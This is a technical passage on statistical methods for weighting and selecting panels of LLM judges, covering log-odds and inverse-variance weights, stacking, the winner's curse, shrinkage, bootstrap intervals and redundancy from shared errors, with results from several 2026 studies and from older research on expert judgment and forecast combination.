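Neither standardising nor inverse-variance weighting accounts for redundancy between judges. Suppose judges A and B are copies of the same model, judge C is a different model, and all three have an error variance of 1. Inverse-variance weighting gives each judge a third of the vote, so the copied model gets two-thirds. The best weights are a quarter each for A and B and a half for C, which reduces the variance of the result from 0.56 to 0.50.

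Regression can find such weights. The organisers fit the human scores to all the judges' scores at once:

human score = a + b₁ × s₁ + b₂ × s₂ + … + error

Least squares finds the values of a and b that minimise the sum of the squared errors. This is a simple form of stacking, which means training a second model to combine the outputs of others. The constant a corrects leniency, and the slopes b correct scale use. Because the program fits the slopes together, each judge's slope reflects only what that judge adds to the rest of the panel. Unlike standardised scores, the result is on the human scale, so the organisers can use it with an existing pass line.

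The slopes can be hard to interpret. Suppose judge A has an error variance of 1, judge B has an error variance of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights for an unbiased average are 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B. B's weight is negative even though its scores rise with quality, because B makes exaggerated versions of A's mistakes and subtracting some of B's score cancels part of A's error. If the correlation is lower in real use than on the exam, the subtraction may make the average worse. Many organisers would do better to require weights of zero or more, which in this case would drop B.

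| Method | Leniency | Scale use | Unequal noise | Redundancy | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | No | No | No | No | None |
| Standardising | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Standardising with inverse-variance weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One variance per judge |
| Stacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | All weights jointly |

Stacking also works for votes, using logistic regression in place of least squares. If the judges err independently, it should arrive at the log-odds weights once it has enough labels. Stacking corrects more than the other methods, but it is also the easiest to overfit, because with too few labels it can fit accidental patterns in the exam.

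### Separate weights for each criterion

A single weight can hide large differences between criteria. The news organisation's exam had 160 pairs that readers labelled and 40 pairs in which one summary contained a factual error. Suppose two judges get these results:

| | Judge X | Weight | Judge Y | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader preference | 112 of 160 (70%) | 0.85 | 120 of 160 (75%) | 1.10 |
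| Factual errors | 36 of 40 (90%) | 2.20 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 0.41 |
| Whole exam | 148 of 200 (74%) | 1.05 | 144 of 200 (72%) | 0.94 |

Judges X and Y look almost the same on the whole exam, but Judge X should have more than five times Judge Y's weight for factual errors. Judge Y should have slightly more weight for reader preference.

Giving each judge a separate weight for each criterion requires human labels for each criterion. Five judges and five criteria need 25 weights, and 200 labels divided among five criteria leave 40 for each. The standard error of a 70% score is about 7 points with 40 labels and about 3 points with 200. Keeping 200 labels for every criterion means buying 1,000. This may cost less than five times as much, because a rater who has already read a summary can answer several questions about it. But a rater who likes the writing may then be too generous about the facts,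 so one rater's answers on different criteria may not be independent.

A compromise is to base each judge's starting weight on its results on the other criteria, then adjust it using the new labels. Judge X got 70% on reader preference, so with the smoothed weight the organisers could start it with 14 imaginary right answers and 6 wrong ones on factual errors. Adding its real results gives 50 right and 10 wrong, and a weight of 1.61 instead of 2.20. Judge Y starts with 15 right and 5 wrong and ends with a weight of 0.62 instead of 0.41. Judge X still has more than twice the weight of Judge Y, but the decision depends less on 40 pairs.

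*AGORA* (2026) shares evidence between criteria in a more elaborate way, by estimating how strongly quality on one criterion is related to quality on another. It also weights each judge by how well its ratings separate good outputs from bad ones. Its advantage over a plain average grows as the judges become more unequal. *Who can we trust?* (2026), which uses pairwise comparisons, also lets a judge's reliability vary between criteria. Both methods learn the weights from the judges' own ratings, which reduces the need for human labels but gives the organisers no direct check on whether the judge with the most weight is the one people agree with.

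## How a small human sample distorts selection and weights

The log-odds formula needs a judge's true accuracy, but an exam only estimates it. Suppose a judge would agree with reliable human labels on 70% of all the items it could see, so its correct weight is 0.85. On an exam of 30 random items, it could easily get 18 or 24 right, and the organisers would then give it a weight of 0.41 or 1.39, respectively.

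### The error in a single weight

The standard error of a log-odds weight is approximately

SE(w) = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of exam items and p is the judge's true accuracy. For the 70% judge and 30 items, it is 0.40, so 95% of exams will give a weight between roughly 0.07 and 1.63. At the bottom of that range, the judge has almost no vote. At the top, it outweighs a judge that really is right 80% of the time.

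| True accuracy | Correct weight | 30 items | 100 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.07 to 1.63 | 0.42 to 1.28 | 0.54 to 1.15 | 0.71 to 0.98 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.49 to 2.28 | 0.90 to 1.88 | 1.04 to 1.73 | 1.23 to 1.54 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.00 to 3.39 | 1.54 to 2.85 | 1.74 to 2.66 | 1.99 to 2.40 |

Halving the width of a range takes four times as many items. The best judges have the noisiest weights, because their weights depend heavily on a few mistakes. A judge that is right 90% of the time makes about three mistakes in 30 items, and one more correct answer by luck raises its weight from 2.20 to 2.64.

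These ranges account only for the random choice of exam items. If the human raters also make mistakes, the organisers can correct the score for those mistakes, but the correction increases the random error in the estimated accuracy. When raters are right 80% of the time, that error becomes two-thirds larger.

### The winner's curse

Suppose that ten judges, each with a true accuracy of 70%, take a 50-item exam and that their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of 6.5 points. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 80% on the exam but will still be right 70% of the time on new items.

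Choosing the judge with the highest score favours judges that were lucky on the test, and their luck does not carry over to new items. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An organiser who reports that the selected judge "agrees with people 80% of the time" overstates its accuracy by ten points, and the judge gets a log-odds weight of 1.39 instead of the 0.85 that matches its true accuracy of 70%. Testing more candidates makes the problem worse, and with 100 equally good judges the best score would average about 85%. Using more items reduces the error, so with ten judges and 200 items the best score would average 75%.

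In practice, judges do differ, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than the rest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula to separate the two. If true accuracies vary between candidates with variance s², and exam luck adds variance e², then

expected real lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

where the lead is the winner's distance above the average candidate. Suppose the ten judges' true accuracies average 70% and have a standard deviation of 5 points. On a 50-item exam, the winner will lead the average by about 12.6 points, of which only 4.7 are real. On a 200-item exam, it will lead by 9.2 points, of which 6.5 are real.

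The winner's curse is milder when judges tend to get the same items wrong. An unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together, which doesn't affect which judge scores highest. If the errors of the ten equally accurate judges had a correlation of 0.5, the best score on 50 items would average about 77% instead of 80%.

A pass mark has the same effect. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% passes a 60% mark on a 50-item exam a little more than half the time, and when it passes, its average score is about 65%. The exam scores of an admitted panel are therefore too high on average, even if nobody selected a single best judge.

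Hu and Tang measured the curse in a related setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. When the program reused the same 16 test items in every round, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 items that played no part in these choices. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

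An organiser who takes a single exam score from each judge should see less inflation than this. But organisers often try several prompts with a judge, keep the one that scores best, then adjust it and test again on the same items. Each attempt counts as another candidate, even though the model is the same.

### When estimated weights do worse than equal weights

Equal weights ignore real differences between judges, but a small exam can't distort them. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently. A simple majority is right 83.7% of the time. On a 30-item exam, they might get 24, 22, 21, 20 and 18 right, which is about the spread expected from chance. With log-odds weights based on these scores, the judge with 24 and either the judge with 22 or the one with 21 can outvote the other three. Letting each of these pairs outvote the rest lowers accuracy by 1.8 points,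 so the weighted panel is right only 80.2% of the time.

The next table estimates the average effect of such errors on three panels of five judges. The numbers are percentage points gained or lost by replacing a simple majority vote with log-odds weights from an exam. The estimates assume that the judges err independently and that the labels are reliable, and they use a normal approximation for the weights.

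| True accuracies | Majority vote | 30 items | 100 items | 200 items | 1,000 items | Exact weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70% | 83.7% | −3.1 | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 74%, 70%, 67%, 65%, 61% | 80.2% | −2.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 90%, 90%, 60%, 60%, 60% | 87.7% | +3.7 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +4.9 | +5.0 |

The middle row is the panel from the earlier comparison of weighting formulas. Exact weights would improve it by 0.3 points, but weights from a 200-item exam make it slightly worse than a majority vote. The exam needs around 400 items for the weights to match a majority vote. In the bottom row, two judges are so much better than the others that even a 30-item exam is worthwhile. The number of labels needed depends mostly on how unequal the judges are, which the organisers don't know before the exam.

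Berend and Kontorovich studied the same problem mathematically and point out that no rule for turning exam results into votes is best for every possible set of true accuracies. The organisers therefore have to make some assumption about the judges. They make one when they smooth the weights by adding imaginary answers to the counts.

They also derive a number of items that guarantees accurate weights. All n judges' weights will be within ε of their correct values, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each judge answers m items and

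m × min(p, 1 − p) ≥ 3 × log(4n/δ) / a², with a = (√(4ε + 1) − 1) / 4

for every judge. For the middle panel in the table, a 95% guarantee that all five weights are within 0.5 takes about 2,060 items. This is very cautious, since the usual normal approximation gives about 140.

The formula is more useful for showing what affects the number of items required. The number of judges has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm, so going from five judges to 50 raises the requirement by only 38%. The frequency of the judge's rarer outcome has a much larger effect. A judge that is right 95% of the time needs about five times as many items as one that is right 74% of the time, because it makes fewer mistakes to count.

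Since nobody knows the true accuracies, Berend and Kontorovich also offer a check that uses only the exam results. The organisers add up 1/√m over the judges to get δ, then test whether

exp(−½ × Σ (p̂ − ½) × ŵ) ≤ δ/2

where p̂ is a judge's exam score and ŵ its log-odds weight. If the condition holds, they use the log-odds weights. If it doesn't, they can fall back on linear weights of p̂ − 0.5.

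With five judges and 200 items, δ/2 is 0.18. If the middle panel's exam scores equalled its true accuracies, the left-hand side would be 0.71, so the panel would fail the check. For five judges scoring 90%, it would be 0.11, so they would pass. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of the panel passing the check and still getting an item wrong is at most 35%. These bounds are too loose to show whether a small panel of LLM judges should use weights, so the organisers need evidence from real judges.

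### Seven judges on four benchmarks

*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its seven judges were six small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and the stronger DeepSeek V4 Flash. They compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, LLMBar and Arena100K (a set of human preferences between chatbot answers), and scored summaries from SummEval for coherence.

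The researchers divided each benchmark's labels into four blocks:

1. The selection block put the judges in order, for example from best to worst.
2. The fitting block set the weights or other parameters of each way of combining the judges.
3. The validation block chose the number of judges and the method.
4. The test block measured the result and played no part in the choices.

They repeated this with 30 random splits. The fitting block ranged from 20 to 800 labels, while the other blocks stayed the same size for each benchmark. Both orders of a pair always went into the same block, so no test pair appeared in another block in reverse order.

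The main comparison was between simple methods, including an average vote, log-odds weights and stacking, and a full table of vote patterns. The table gives every combination of answers its own prediction. If the first four judges chose answer A and the other three chose B, the prediction is how often people preferred A when the judges split in exactly that way. This can capture any interaction between judges, such as one judge being trustworthy only when another disagrees with it. But seven judges with three possible answers each can produce 2,187 patterns, and most of them will never occur in a fitting block of a few hundred labels. For those, the table uses the overall average.

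The measure was the mean squared error between the panel's prediction and the human label, so lower scores are better. On the pairwise benchmarks, always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

The simple methods had a lower error in 16 of the 20 combinations of benchmark and fitting budget, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 11 of them. The table had a lower error in the other four, but the interval included zero each time. All 30 splits drew on the same items, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

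On LLMBar, the table's disadvantage grew from 0.004 with 20 fitting labels to 0.021 with 300, so a shortage of labels wasn't its only problem. Even the best table Zhu and colleagues could have picked knowing the test results never materially beat the best simple method. There was apparently little interaction between these judges for a table to learn.

The table did do better on synthetic data with strong interactions. In one test, the right answer depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges voted a certain way, so no single judge's vote was informative. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 fitting labels to 0.061 with 512, by which point the labels covered every pattern in the test. Real judges are unlikely to behave like this. A milder case, in which two conditions had to hold together, shows the trade-off more realistically. With 50 labels, linear stacking had slightly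 lower error than the table (0.137 versus 0.139). With 3,000 labels, the table had lower error (0.107 versus 0.115).

All of this compares simple fitting with complex fitting. It doesn't show that equal weights are better than unequal ones, because most of the simple methods use unequal weights. The appendix has a more direct comparison at each benchmark's largest fitting budget:

| Method | RewardBench | LLMBar | SummEval | Arena100K |
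|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting labels | 800 | 300 | 800 | 400 |
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.045 | 0.234 |
| Equal weights | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.021 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.229 |
| Linear stacking | 0.023 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.231 |
| Logistic stacking | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.059 | 0.228 |

On LLMBar, averaging the judges' votes was barely better than predicting 50% every time, and worse than using the best single judge. Judges that prefer LLMBar's polished wrong answers can make the average less accurate. Log-odds weights reduced the error by a fifth, and stacking reduced it further. On RewardBench and Arena100K, log-odds weights improved on equal weights by only 0.001 and 0.002, about the size of the standard errors.

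On SummEval, equal weights beat log-odds weights. This is probably due more to the method than to label noise, since the log-odds version first reduced each 1-to-5 score to high or low. The equal-weight results in this table also required some labels, which Zhu and colleagues used to fit a curve that turned the average vote into a probability.

These figures come from 300 to 800 fitting labels, more than many organisers have. In a separate test with 16 or 64 labels in total, the researchers compared a fixed default (log-odds weights for pairs and linear stacking for scores) with a free choice among many methods and panel sizes. The default did better in six of eight comparisons and practically tied in a seventh. With 16 labels, both approaches had errors above 0.25 on LLMBar and Arena100K, so ignoring the judges and predicting 50% would have produced smaller errors.

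### Older evidence from experts and forecasters

Researchers have argued about performance weights for human experts for decades. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts estimate uncertain quantities, such as the failure rate of a reactor part. They also answer seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will learn. The model scores each expert's answers to the seed questions for statistical accuracy and informativeness (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). An expert is statistically accurate if the true values fall inside the expert's 90% ranges about 90% of the time, and informative if those ranges are narrow. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cutoff.

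The method works like a qualification exam with a pass mark and unequal weights. Many studies have only about ten seed questions, so the weights are noisy. The method can also choose the cutoff that gives the panel its best score on those same questions, so a good result on them is unsurprising.

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 17 years of such studies, in which performance weights usually beat equal weights on the seed questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, doubted that the advantage would hold on questions that had not been used to set the weights.

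The two sides then tested this by using some seed questions to set the experts' weights and others to score the panel. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time. Performance weights and equal weights both beat the best single expert, but performance weights lost much of their apparent advantage and no longer clearly beat equal weights. *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance* (2014) tried many divisions of the questions and found strong support for Cooke's method.

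Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 later studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and test them. When they used different questions for each step, performance weights still won in 26 of the 33 on a combined measure of accuracy and informativeness, but equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone. The advantage of performance weights for these experts therefore seems real but smaller than the original comparisons suggested, and it comes from narrower ranges. Colson and Cooke also note that true out-of-sample tests are rarely possible, because the quantities that experts are hired to estimate usually remain unknown.

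Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of several forecasts does at least as well as an average with estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Graefe reanalysed a published study that was meant to demonstrate a sophisticated weighting method on US presidential elections, and found that the method's error was 31% higher than that of the plain average.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to sampling error in the weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, make the same point about human judges with short track records. But the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that sampling error can explain the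 puzzle only if the best possible weights would have improved little on equal weights.

*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows both sides of this in a simulation that compares equal weights with two kinds of estimated weights, using two forecasts and 30 past observations. The simplified weights use only the size of each forecast's errors, while the full weights also use the correlation between the errors. The table gives the change in error variance compared with equal weights in three of the paper's cases.

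| Case | Simplified weights | Full weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts about equally good | +0.2% | +3.5% |
| One forecast clearly better | −5.5% | −5.6% |
| One forecast much better | −14.3% | −15.6% |

The simplified weights captured nearly all of the gain when the forecasts differed and lost almost no accuracy when they didn't. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the correlations. This supports starting with log-odds or inverse-variance weights and moving to stacking only with plenty of labels. A panel of seven judges has 21 correlations to estimate, whereas Claeskens and colleagues had one. Their simulation does not cover panels with several near-copies of one judge, where ignoring the correlations could substantially reduce accuracy.

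Testing whether the weights help is also difficult. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) proves that, in general settings, standard tests of accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from simple ones when both combine the same forecasts. LLM panels have a similar problem. In the five-judge panel with accuracies from 61% to 74%, exact log-odds weights beat a majority vote by so little that the organisers would need about 50,000 labelled items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a difference that small, it hardly matters which rule they choose, and equal weights are simpler.

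### Splitting the labels

Suppose the organisers have five judges and 200 labelled pairs. They can choose between weighting rules and still get an honest estimate of the panel's accuracy in this way:

1. Set aside 80 pairs at random as held-out labels before looking at any results. Pairs from the same article should stay together.
2. Write down a short list of rules to compare, such as equal weights, log-odds weights and the best single judge.
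3. Divide the other 120 pairs into five groups of 24. Fit each rule on four groups and score it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has served as the test. This is five-fold cross-validation.
4. Keep equal weights unless another rule beats them by more than one standard error of the difference.
5. Refit the chosen rule on all 120 pairs, score it once on the 80 held-out pairs, and report that score.

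The organisers have to repeat every step that uses human labels within each round of cross-validation. If they first use all 120 pairs to pick the best prompt or drop the weakest judges, the labels in the fifth group have influenced the panel. They also still need held-out labels, because they chose the winning rule for its high cross-validation score, which makes that score slightly too high.

Held-out labels remove the winner's curse but not ordinary sampling error. A panel that is right 75% of the time could easily score from 66% to 84% on 80 pairs. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 held-out items were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

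Zhu and colleagues suggest splitting the labels 1:2:1 between selection, fitting and validation, but the exact proportions seem to matter little. When they tried four splits of the same total, the error on each benchmark changed by no more than 0.002. Those totals ranged from 500 to 1,400 labels, though, and a poor split could do more harm with only 200.

### Keeping the candidate list short

Each additional rule or panel compared makes it more likely that the winner scored best by luck. Twenty candidate judges can form 15,504 different panels of five, and an organiser who searches all of them for the best score on 120 pairs will almost certainly find one that looks much better than it is.

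Zhu and colleagues found little benefit in using validation labels to choose the number of judges as well as the method. On all four benchmarks, the error was the same or slightly lower when they used all seven judges and used the labels only to choose among the simple methods.

They also tested a cautious rule for very small samples, which switched away from the default only when the intervals of one standard error around the two estimates didn't overlap. With 64 labels, this rule did better than a free choice on all four benchmarks, but always keeping the default did better still on three of them.

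### Shrinking towards equal weights

Organisers don't have to choose between equal weights and the full differences in the exam scores. Shrinkage moves each judge's score part of the way towards the panel's average, by an amount that depends on how much of the variation looks like luck:

1. Calculate the average exam score and the variance of the judges' scores around it.
2. Calculate the variance that luck alone would produce, p̄(1 − p̄)/n, where p̄ is the average score and n is the number of items.
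3. Subtract this from the observed variance and divide the result by the observed variance. This is the share of the variation that appears to be real. If it is negative, set it to zero.
4. Multiply each judge's distance from the average by this share, and use the adjusted scores to calculate the weights.

The five equally accurate judges got 24, 22, 21, 20 and 18 right out of 30. Luck alone would produce more variation than that, so the share attributed to real differences in accuracy is zero. Every judge gets the same weight, which is correct.

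For judges that scored 74%, 70%, 67%, 65% and 61% on 200 items, the observed variance is 24.3 squared points, of which luck accounts for about 11.0. The remaining share is 0.55, so each adjusted score keeps 55% of its original distance from the mean. The adjusted scores are 71.0%, 68.8%, 67.2%, 66.1% and 63.9%. With the original weights, the best two judges could narrowly outvote the other three. With the adjusted weights, they lose by 1.95 to 1.69, so the panel gives the same answers as a majority vote.

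This calculation assumes that the judges' exam errors are independent. When judges tend to fail on the same items, luck produces smaller differences between their scores, and the method shrinks those differences too much. Hu and Tang avoid this by using the results on each item to estimate how much noise the candidates share. In one of their tests, 16-item scores overstated the winners' lead by 5.0 points on average, and shrinkage reduced the error to within 0.6 points. But their estimates of shared noise from a single run were imprecise, and the organisers' estimates are likely to be imprecise too, since they have only five judges.

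### Bootstrap intervals for the weights

Organisers can also use the bootstrap to see how much the weights could have changed with a different sample of items. For the 200-item exam, they would do this:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the exam, with replacement, and keep all the judges' answers to each item together.
2. Recalculate every weight.
3. Note which groups of judges could now outvote the rest.
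4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The middle 95% of a judge's recalculated weights gives an interval for that judge's weight. Keeping the answers together preserves any tendency of the judges to make the same mistakes.

The record of which judges could outvote the others is often more informative than the intervals. Suppose the judges in the panel that scored 74%, 70%, 67%, 65% and 61% err independently. The best two could then outvote the other three in about 64% of the samples, and the judges that scored 74% and 67% could outvote the other three in about 32%. An organiser seeing this would have little reason to prefer the fitted weights to a majority vote.

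The bootstrap fails for a judge with a perfect score. If a judge got all 10 items right, every bootstrap sample will also be all correct, so its interval will have zero width. Smoothing the counts makes the weight finite but doesn't widen the interval. An exact binomial interval is better, and it shows that the judge's true accuracy could be as low as 69%.

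## Weak judges and judges that share errors

A longer exam measures each judge's accuracy more precisely, but even a perfectly measured score can't show whether two judges make the same mistakes. Take three judges that are each right 75% of the time. If they err independently, a majority vote is right 84.4% of the time. If they are copies of one model and always agree, it is right 75% of the time. Their exam scores, and any weights based on those scores, are the same in both cases.

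A pass mark can make this worse. Suppose two other candidates are right 65% of the time but err independently of everyone else. A panel of these two and one of the copies is right 76.4% of the time, slightly more often than the three copies. A pass mark of 70% would admit the copies and reject both independent candidates.

The exam already records which items each judge got wrong, so the organisers can detect shared errors by comparing those records item by item.

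### Effective votes

The phi coefficient measures how much two judges' errors overlap. It is the correlation between two lists, one per judge, with a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. If two judges each get 30 of 100 items wrong and their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about 9 items, and phi will be about zero. If they are both wrong on 17 items, phi is (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.38. If they are wrong on the same 30 items, phi is 1.

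Averaging several judges reduces random error, but less so when their errors are correlated. The number of independent judges that would reduce it by the same amount is the panel's number of effective votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the mean phi over all pairs. The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on surveys, in which neighbours often give similar answers.

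In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the number of effective votes in a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one task, the judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. With the same mean correlation, five judges would have 1.95 effective votes, and a panel of any size could have no more than 1/0.391, or 2.56.

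The formula describes how much averaging reduces random error among judges with similar error rates. It doesn't show that the panel is exactly as accurate as two independent judges, or predict whether a majority vote will beat the panel's best member.

Some of the overlap also comes from the items. When Kohli independently drew ten human labels at random for each item, they were worth only 5.8 effective votes. Labels often differ from the majority view on items that divide people, and this alone makes their errors correlated. Nine judges would therefore be expected to provide fewer than nine effective votes, but their 2.18 is still less than half the human figure.

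The estimate settled down with about 200 to 300 items, so a 200-item exam is roughly large enough to calculate it.

### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli used four tasks of 1,000 items each. Three came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. In two of these, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. In the fourth task, from RewardBench, it picks the better of two answers.

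| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights equal to accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights based on error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

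The best single judge beat the majority vote on three of the four tasks, by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Kohli picked that judge using the same 1,000 items on which it was scored, so its score includes some luck, but choosing the luckiest of nine equally good judges would add less than two points.

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors, those counts would have been about 29 and close to zero. Kohli's prediction of 94% allows for some items being harder than others, but it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so items that are easy for people and hard for language models would still count as evidence of shared errors. The cause makes little difference to an organiser, because the panel is wrong either way.

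Using judges from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same family had a mean error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

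Removing a judge sometimes improved the panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the fifth most accurate of the nine judges, but the majority vote on MNLI was 1.3 points more accurate without it. Removing Llama 4 Scout, which was slightly less accurate than Gemini but whose errors overlapped less with the others', made the panel slightly worse. Choosing between the two by individual accuracy would therefore have kept Gemini, the less useful judge for the panel.

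Shared errors also make a panel's agreement misleading. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. An organisation that skips human checks whenever its panel is unanimous could therefore miss many more mistakes than it expects.

Log-odds weights have the same problem, because adding them counts shared evidence several times. In Li's experiment with 38 judges on JudgeBench, the weighted panel was at least 90% confident on 87% of the pairs but right on only 78% of those.

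### Why accuracy weights made almost no difference

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for judges that share errors. But the nine judges were also about equally accurate, so weighting their votes would have made little difference even if their errors had been independent. The next table applies the two-answer log-odds formula to the published MNLI error rates.

| Judge | Accuracy | Log-odds weight |
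|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 71.8% | 0.935 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 0.852 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.9% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 0.735 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.8% | 0.699 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 66.2% | 0.672 |
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% | 0.593 |

Nine judges can split five to four in 126 ways. With these weights, the majority loses in only one of them, when the four most accurate judges oppose the other five. The four win that vote by 3.3034 to 3.3011, and would have lost it if DeepSeek-V3 had made one more mistake in 1,000 items.

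MNLI has three possible answers, so the correct formula adds log 2, about 0.69, to every judge's weight. This favours the larger group: the five now beat the four by 6.77 to 6.08, and no five-to-four split would be overturned.

Kohli's accuracy weights are even closer to equal. On MNLI, no smaller group of judges could outweigh a larger one, so the weights could change the result only on the 11 items where the vote was tied. The gain of 0.2 points amounts to two items. On a task with two answers, accuracy weights let four judges outvote five only if the average accuracy of the five is less than four-fifths that of the four. That is unlikely on RewardBench, where the best judge was right 95.5% of the time and the majority vote 92.7%.

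So the experiment is good evidence that the judges were redundant, but a weak test of weighting. Following the best judge alone is also a weighting scheme, with a weight of one for that judge and zero for the rest. On SNLI, this closed nearly half of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent errors, while accuracy weights closed none of it. Both methods need human labels, but picking one judge requires much less detail from them than estimating nine weights.

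Weights based on error correlations beat the majority vote by 0.4 to 1.4 points on three tasks but did 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI. With nine judges, there are 36 pairwise correlations to estimate, so errors in those estimates could explain the loss.

### Replacing top scorers with different judges

If weights can't remove the redundancy, organisers can try choosing a less redundant panel. Li and colleagues tested this with 32 newer models from ten companies, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used the same three language tasks as Kohli, plus 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

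Newer models don't seem to err more independently. On the three language tasks, the 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes, which implies a mean error correlation of 0.43 to 0.49. For Kohli's nine judges, the mean correlation was 0.33 to 0.39. The pools differ in other ways, and the larger one includes as many as five models from one company, but its size did not eliminate shared errors.

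The researchers also measured diversity against the full distribution of human labels. The 32 judges' deviations from that distribution were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 random human labels per item. But the panel's votes reproduced the distribution only as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 random human labels would. High diversity alone isn't enough, because judges can be wrong in many different ways and still be wrong on average.

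For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the judges with the highest individual accuracy. They tried every way of replacing one or two of them, then picked the most diverse panel that was more accurate than the original. They found such a panel for both sizes on all four datasets. Diversity rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth, while the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd.

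The accuracy gains are probably too high, because the researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates using the same items on which they reported its accuracy. A gain of 0.1 points is also only one item in 1,000. The number of successful swaps is better evidence. On SNLI, 118 of the 175 possible single swaps in the seven-judge panel improved both accuracy and diversity. On MNLI, only 13 of 135 did in the five-judge panel. These results show that the highest scorers don't necessarily form the best panel, but an organiser shouldn't expect a particular swap to raise accuracy on new items.

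### Should weak judges stay on the panel?

In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li goes further and argues against dropping judges just because their accuracy is low. The argument starts from a theorem that an extra judge could never make predictions worse on average if we knew the exact probability of each answer for every possible combination of votes. The judge would improve them unless its votes added no information. Even a biased judge can help if its bias is predictable, or if its disagreement with the others marks an item as uncertain.

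The theorem is correct, but organisers have to estimate those probabilities from a limited number of labels. Li therefore tested the idea on four benchmarks: JudgeBench, RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and LLMBar. Li combined the votes using log-odds weights, then used labelled pairs to fit a curve that corrected the panel's confidence. Li compared the full panel with the three, five or ten most accurate judges by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. The loss is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.01 if it is 99%.

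After the correction, the full panel had a lower loss than the best five judges on all four benchmarks. The full panel's loss was 0.016 on JudgeBench and 0.006 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.019 and 0.013 for the best five. Li concludes that organisers should normally keep every judge whose replies a program can read, unless the judge is reliably worse than chance.

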